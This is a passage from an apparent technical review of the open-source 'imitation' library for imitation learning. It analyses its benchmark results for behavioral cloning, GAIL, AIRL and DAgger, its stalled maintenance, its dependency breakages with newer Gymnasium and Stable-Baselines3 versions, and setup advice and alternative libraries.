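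Reruns also gave different numbers. In the discussion of that proposal (hacobe, 2023), a contributor reported a return of 1,794 for behavioral cloning on Ant, compared with 1,953 in the paper. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.20), but a run the day before had given a different result, and the contributor argued for rerunning the whole benchmark.

### The version 1.0 benchmark

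The new results came with version 1.0 in October 2023 and use ten runs per task. The mean normalised scores are 0.995 for DAgger, 0.939 for GAIL, 0.932 for behavioral cloning and 0.792 for AIRL.

Better hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) probably don't explain AIRL's recovery on Ant. In *Add scripts and configs for hyperparameter tuning*, taufeeque9 (2023) says that the first draft of the 2022 paper already used the tuned settings from that code change. The environments did change, however. The 2022 runs used version 0 of the seals tasks, which relied on the older Gym interface, and the 1.0 runs used version 1. According to seals' *Releases*, the package moved to Gymnasium, Gym's successor, in version 0.2.

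The experts' returns also changed. The 1.0 summary doesn't list them, but they can be inferred from the raw and normalised scores. On Ant, Swimmer and Walker they are within about 7% of the 2022 values. On HalfCheetah the expert's return fell from 3,465 to roughly 1,670, and on Hopper from 2,631 to roughly 204. It is unclear whether these changes come from the tasks or the experts.

The Hopper result is the stranger of the two. The standard version of the task gives one point for every step on which the robot is upright, plus a reward for moving forward. If the seals version does the same, an expert that earns 204 points in 1,000 steps probably spends most of the episode on the ground. A normalised score of 1.00 would then mean only that the imitator earns about as much reward as a poor expert.

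The two benchmarks don't show whether AIRL itself improved on Ant or got worse on HalfCheetah, but both show that it is unreliable. In both, it was the weakest of the four on average and did poorly on Walker. Its ten HalfCheetah scores in the 1.0 set have a standard deviation of 0.41.

DAgger's lead is probably smaller than it looks. On HalfCheetah, GAIL's return of 1,595 became a normalised score of 0.963, while DAgger's return of 1,615 became 1.017, which is too large a difference if both used the same expert score. DAgger's figures imply an expert return of about 1,580, and its scores on the other tasks also imply a weaker expert than the other algorithms had. Normalised against the other algorithms' experts, DAgger's mean score would be about 0.96. This is still the highest of the four, as expected for a method that can query the expert for more data.

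The summary also gives interquartile means (IQMs), which average the middle half of the scores to limit the effect of a few unusual runs. AIRL's IQM is 0.918, much higher than its mean, because it leaves out the worst quarter of the runs. Someone deciding whether to use AIRL needs to know about those runs, so the mean and the individual tasks are more useful here. There also seems to be an error in the calculation or the table, because GAIL's IQM of 0.957 falls outside its 95% interval of 0.965 to 0.970. The intervals for the combined scores are therefore hard to trust.

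All these scores are probably somewhat optimistic because of how the developers chose the hyperparameters. The tuning script that taufeeque9, ernestum and ZiyueWang25 added picks the settings with the highest mean return, then tests them again on new seeds. Retesting guards against settings that scored well by luck, but the procedure still needs the true reward, so someone who uses imitation learning because they lack a reward function can't tune this way. The tuned settings also cover only these five tasks.

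The published benchmarks include no scores for preference comparisons, SQIL, the density method or MCE IRL. When taufeeque9 proposed the tuning scripts, preference comparisons still needed tuning on every environment. A researcher who uses one of these four as a baseline has to show separately that it works.

### How many demonstrations cloning needs

Behavioral cloning and GAIL differ by only 0.007 in the 1.0 means, so these tasks barely separate them, probably because the learners had plenty of data. Gleave and colleagues don't report the number of demonstrations. That setting is blank in the AIRL run files from 2022, so the algorithm presumably used every episode in the expert's file. The run files also list the expert's average over 104 episodes. If those 104 episodes were the demonstrations, each learner had about 100,000 examples of what the expert does.

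Kostrikov and colleagues found that cloning competes with GAIL when it has complete demonstrations. To make the task harder, they followed GAIL's inventors and kept only every twentieth step. This is a slightly unnatural way to make data scarce, because the remaining steps still come from all parts of the episode. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2023), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, instead reduced the number of complete demonstrations. They wrote their own implementations, gave each method the same tuning budget and ran the best settings with ten seeds. These are the interquartile mean returns:

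| Demonstrations | Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Behavioral cloning | 588 | 52 | 701 | 909 |
| 5 | GAIL | 5,439 | 11,239 | 3,518 | 5,110 |
| 10 | Behavioral cloning | 2,179 | 184 | 1,139 | 4,688 |
| 10 | GAIL | 5,368 | 11,571 | 3,581 | 5,042 |
| 25 | Behavioral cloning | 4,698 | 5,551 | 3,272 | 4,956 |
| 25 | GAIL | 5,558 | 11,392 | 3,468 | 5,056 |

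GAIL performs about as well with five demonstrations as with 25. With 25, behavioral cloning nearly matches GAIL on three tasks but remains far behind on HalfCheetah. Episodes in those three tasks can end early, so their length might have leaked information about the reward and helped GAIL. HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length and the gap is largest there, so this leak can't be the main explanation for GAIL's advantage.

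This GAIL was heavily improved, though. It used SAC, and its tuning covered several reward formulas and ways of regularising the discriminator. The 2021 version of *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* ran GAIL with PPO in a different simulator, on data from an agent that was still training. GAIL returned −863 on HalfCheetah and 13 on Hopper, while cloning returned 509 and 1,006. GAIL's results depend heavily on the rest of the setup, and imitation's version may not do as well with five demonstrations as the table suggests.

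Cloning is also much faster. In the 2021 timing test on Hopper, it took 18 seconds, while GAIL took about 44 minutes for a million steps. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank recommend always including cloning as a baseline, and it seems sensible to run it first in any project with more than a couple of dozen demonstrations.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares a new method with cloning, GAIL and a more recent adversarial algorithm, using 64 demonstrations per task. The new method matched the best of the others on Hopper and Walker, and clearly beat all of them on the harder Humanoid task. The comparison used just three seeds, but it also suggests that Hopper and Walker are too easy to separate good methods when demonstrations are plentiful.

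*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), which trained roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate larger ones, also found that DAgger did better than cloning on both classic control and MuJoCo tasks. DAgger's MuJoCo policies still fell short of their experts on average, unlike those in imitation's benchmark, but this may be because this study's policies were deliberately small.

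### Demonstrations from people

The experts in imitation's benchmarks are trained agents, which tend to act consistently, whereas people hesitate, make mistakes and solve the same problem in different ways. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) and found that synthetic demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank summarise the study as showing that the best hyperparameters for one kind of data aren't always the best for the other. The best form of the learned reward can also differ. The library's tuned settings are therefore only a starting point for human data, and the ranking of the four algorithms might change too.

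Human demonstrations aren't necessarily worse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes cases in which policies trained on human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison could not. A low error on the demonstrations is weak evidence of success, so someone with human data and no reward function should run the policy repeatedly from varied starting points and count how often it completes the task.

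## Research that used the library, and the state of its maintenance

Most of the library's published scores come from its own developers, who could fix any problem they ran into. Other people have run one of its algorithms for comparison or built a new method on it. A citation doesn't show which of these a researcher did, or whether they ran the code at all.

Download counts are also a weak measure of how many people use the library. Ecosyste.ms counted 3,905 downloads from PyPI, the standard Python package index, in one month in mid-2025. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people was probably much smaller. Ecosyste.ms lists only two packages and ten repositories that depend on the library, but its list doesn't include private research code.

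### A competition baseline that stopped working

MineRL BASALT is a competition in which agents learn Minecraft tasks that have no programmed reward, such as finding a cave. The organisers gave participants a behavioral cloning script to start from. In *Error of running the BC baseline code*, a thread on the competition's forum, a participant reported that this script crashed because a constructor no longer accepted the `policy_class` argument. An organiser replied that the script had worked at release but some of its dependencies had since changed. The organiser guessed that the imitation library was responsible and advised installing an older version.

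The participant knew from the crash that something was wrong, but if an update changes a default setting, the script still runs and gives a different score. A paper that uses the library as a baseline should therefore state the exact versions of imitation and Stable-Baselines3 (SB3), along with the algorithm's settings.

### New methods built on the code

Around the start of 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a user called mertalbaba opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) titled "RILE file is created by copying AIRL file". AIRL's training loop was evidently close enough to RILE's to serve as a starting point, though later fixes to the original file don't reach a copy. The pull request closed, and RILE isn't in the current release.

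Toloka's preference gatherer, which collects judgements from crowd workers, replaces one class and leaves the rest of the preference loop unchanged, so Toloka has less code to maintain. This works well when a new method changes only one step, but a method that changes how the policy and the reward network interact probably needs its own training loop.

Open feature requests include hierarchical behavioral cloning, more algorithms that learn from states without actions, and recurrent reward networks, which can remember earlier observations. A researcher who needs any of these would probably have to add it.

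### Releases since the paper

Gleave and colleagues published their paper in 2022, soon after version 0.3. Later releases made the library easier to use and moved it to a new environment interface. The dates and changes below come from imitation's release notes and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation*.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3.0 | July 2022 | Preference comparisons, Windows support, a more stable format for saved demonstrations |
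| 0.3.1 | July 2022 | Ensembles of reward networks, end of support for Python 3.7 |
| 0.4.0 | July 2023 | Loading of models and data from Hugging Face, selection of comparisons by ensemble disagreement |
| 1.0.0 | October 2023 | Gymnasium instead of Gym, tuned settings and benchmarks, SQIL |
| 1.0.1 | January 2025 | A fix for data on the wrong device, documentation and test repairs |

The move to Gymnasium is the change most likely to affect an old project. According to the README, the library no longer supports the older Gym interface. Someone with a Gym environment can convert it with Shimmy, a compatibility package, or stay on version 0.4.0. Converting makes more sense for new work, since 0.4.0 lacks SQIL and the tuned settings.

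Version 1.0.1 came more than 14 months after 1.0.0 but contains little new code. Its main fix is for a crash that could occur when the library put some of the data on one device, such as the processor, and some on another, such as the graphics card. M. Ernestus, one of the developers, proposed this fix about a year before the release.

### Activity since January 2025

The developers published two releases three days apart in July 2022, but in the year to the end of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded three new pull requests and no merges. Two of those pull requests closed after an average of 24 seconds, which is too fast for a review.

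As of June 2026, the repository had not changed since 7 January 2025, the day version 1.0.1 appeared on PyPI. Installing from GitHub therefore doesn't provide features or fixes that the PyPI release lacks.

The backlog has grown slowly, from 73 open issues and 19 open pull requests in February 2025 (RepositoryStats, 2025) to 78 and 19 in June 2026. It seems more likely that users have stopped reporting bugs than that few bugs remain, because the nine issues from the year to August 2025 drew an average of 0.44 comments each, compared with 2.19 over the project's history.

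Interest in the library has nonetheless kept growing. Its GitHub stars rose from 1,443 in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, to 1,576 at the end of August and about 1,800 by mid-2026. Stars measure attention, but they do not indicate whether anyone will fix bugs.

The repository has no archive notice, and in July 2026 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) still pinned it first on its GitHub page. But CHAI has updated other projects more recently than imitation, including a highway-driving simulator in April 2026, so it seems to have moved its effort elsewhere. The companion package seals hasn't changed since September 2023.

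A few people also hold much of the knowledge of the code. Steven Wang and Adam Gleave made 424 of the 657 commits (65%), and Ernestus made the only commit in the year to May 2025. New users will probably have to fix problems without help from any of them.

### Old code and newer dependencies

The imitation library relies on several packages that change over time, though a quiet repository doesn't make algorithms such as GAIL out of date. The table compares package versions from when the developers wrote the 1.0.1 code with the newest ones in mid-2026, using Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* and Gymnasium's release notes.

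| Package | Period of the 1.0.1 code | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.8 to 3.10 listed by imitation | 3.10 or later required by SB3 |
| SB3 | 2.2.1 | 2.9.0 |
| Gymnasium | 0.29.1 | 1.3.0 |
| PyTorch | 2.1 | 2.8 or later required by SB3 |
| NumPy | 1.x | 2.x supported by SB3 |

Python 3.10 is the only version that appears in both columns. The imitation README requires Python 3.8 or later and sets no upper limit, so pip may well install the library on a version newer than 3.10. *dev-python/imitation*, a package listing for Gentoo Linux, offers build options for Python 3.11 to 3.14. Neither the README nor the listing shows that the library works on these newer versions.

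SB3 2.2.1 is the oldest sensible version to use with imitation 1.0.1, and the closest to what the developers were using. Before 1.0.1, imitation contained a workaround called `FloatReward`, and a developer had opened an issue to remove it once the next version of SB3 came out. That version was 2.2.1, and imitation 1.0.1 no longer has the workaround.

Newer versions of SB3 can change results without causing an error. SB3's DQN, the default algorithm inside SQIL, used to collect 50,000 steps before it started learning. Version 2.3.0 lowered that default to 100 and also changed the defaults for TD3, another algorithm that SQIL can use. With default settings, the documentation's 1,000-step SQIL example would end before learning began under SB3 2.2.1, but not under 2.3.0. Setting these values explicitly would prevent the changed defaults from affecting comparisons of SQIL results.

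Gymnasium 1.0, released in October 2024, made bigger breaking changes. It removed or renamed several wrappers, including the old video recorder, so code that imports them under their old names fails. It also stopped automatically registering environments from outside packages. A script now has to import a package before creating one of its environments, or Gymnasium may not find it.

Gymnasium 1.0 also changed when a parallel environment restarts after finishing an episode. Earlier versions restarted it within the same step and stored the final observation separately, while 1.0 restarts it on the next step. Code written for the old behaviour can record a false transition from the end of one episode to the start of the next, which would contaminate demonstrations without causing an error. The imitation library normally uses SB3's own system for parallel environments, so this mostly affects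 people who collect data with Gymnasium's. Gymnasium 1.1 restored the old behaviour as an option.

Gymnasium 1.2 moved versions 2 and 3 of the MuJoCo robot tasks into a separate package, Gymnasium-Robotics. Repeating an older experiment that used `Humanoid-v3` therefore requires either installing that package or switching to a newer version of the task, and scores from different versions may not be comparable.

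### Failures that users report

Several of the open issues listed by Ecosyste.ms affect ordinary use. Most were each reported by only one person, so some may be due to mistakes in that person's setup.

A common plan is to clone an expert and then improve the policy with reinforcement learning. Two users report errors when they try this, one while passing a cloned policy to SB3's PPO. One workaround is to create the PPO agent first and give its policy to the behavioral cloning trainer, so that both algorithms train the same network. PPO's estimate of future rewards is still untrained after cloning, so its first updates can damage the cloned policy. A low initial learning rate should help.

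Another user couldn't reload `FeedForward32Policy`, the small network that behavioral cloning uses by default. The same user proposed a fix, but nobody has merged it. In the meantime, users can save only the network's weights and load them into a newly built policy. Testing the save and load steps before a long run helps avoid training a policy that can't be reloaded.

An open pull request would reduce what its author calls excessive memory use in preference comparisons. Two others would add benchmarks for preference comparisons and tuning code for both preference comparisons and SQIL. Merging these two would have helped fill in the missing scores for both algorithms, and a researcher who needs a baseline could start from them.

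There are also reports that GAIL doesn't train on images, that its logs don't appear in TensorBoard (a tool for plotting training runs), and that saving demonstrations fails because of a file path's type. The image report is hard to judge from its title, since GAIL is difficult to train on images even with correct code. The path error is clearer, and there is a proposed fix in another open pull request.

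The MIT licence lets anyone copy these fixes into their own version. Some people already publish copies, including `imitation-qjm`, which has been on PyPI since May 2025. It lists the original repository as its home page, but a different person uploaded it. The official release is named `imitation`.

### Setting up a working environment

For a new project, the safest approach is to give the library an environment of its own, with versions from the period of its code. The following commands do this on Linux or macOS:

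```
python3.10 -m venv imitation-env
source imitation-env/bin/activate
pip install "imitation==1.0.1" "stable-baselines3==2.2.1" \
    "gymnasium==0.29.1" "torch==2.1.*" "numpy<2"
pip check
pip freeze > requirements.txt
```

SB3's developers were testing with PyTorch 2.1 when they released SB3 2.2.1. The commands exclude NumPy 2 because it came out after that release. `pip check` reports conflicts between the installed packages. The last command records the version of every package, including indirect dependencies, so that a colleague can rebuild the same environment. For Macs with ARM processors, imitation's *Installation* instructions also give two environment variables to set first, because of a bug in the grpcio package.

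The shortened pendulum commands from the README are a good first test, because training can fail even after a successful installation. A good second test is to save a policy, load it in a new Python session and check that it outputs the same actions. It makes sense to add a custom environment only after both tests pass.

Old versions also carry a security risk. SB3 2.9.0 raised its minimum PyTorch version to 2.8 because of a published vulnerability, while the commands above install PyTorch 2.1. This matters little for experiments on an isolated machine, but more for a public service or anyone who loads models from strangers, because loading a saved PyTorch object can run code hidden inside it.

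A project that must use current packages should work on its own copy of the library and update one dependency at a time. SB3 2.9.0 still accepts Gymnasium 0.29.1, so the project can update SB3 and PyTorch first and Gymnasium later. After each update, rerunning a small experiment with fixed seeds will catch some of the changes that don't raise errors.

### Alternatives for particular jobs

SB3 is actively maintained, with releases in April and June 2026. It provides reinforcement-learning algorithms but no imitation algorithms. Someone who needs only behavioral cloning could write it on top of SB3 in an afternoon. GAIL and AIRL are much easier to get subtly wrong, so the imitation library's existing code is more useful for those.

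For robots, the obvious alternative is LeRobot, Hugging Face's library for recording demonstrations and training policies on them. It supports real robot arms and includes policies that predict several actions at once, which suit human demonstrations better than imitation's small default network. It concentrates on learning policies directly, so it doesn't replace imitation for someone who wants to compare GAIL with AIRL or inspect a learned reward.

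d3rlpy is a library for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded steps without any further interaction. It includes behavioral cloning, but most of its algorithms also need a reward for every recorded step. With such data, it can sometimes produce a policy better than the one that generated the recordings. Without rewards, a user is mostly left with cloning, and d3rlpy offers no equivalent of AIRL to infer them.

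TRL, another Hugging Face library, is better suited to training language models from preferences because it handles large language models, which imitation wasn't designed for. Its reward trainer fits the same Bradley-Terry model as imitation's preference comparisons, but to pairs of texts instead of fragments of behaviour. TRL has no ready-made loop for running a simulated robot, cutting its episodes into fragments and training a controller from preferences between them.

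None of these packages offers DAgger, GAIL, AIRL and preference comparisons through one interface for control tasks. A researcher who needs to compare those methods still has a good reason to use imitation, provided someone on the project is willing to maintain the code.
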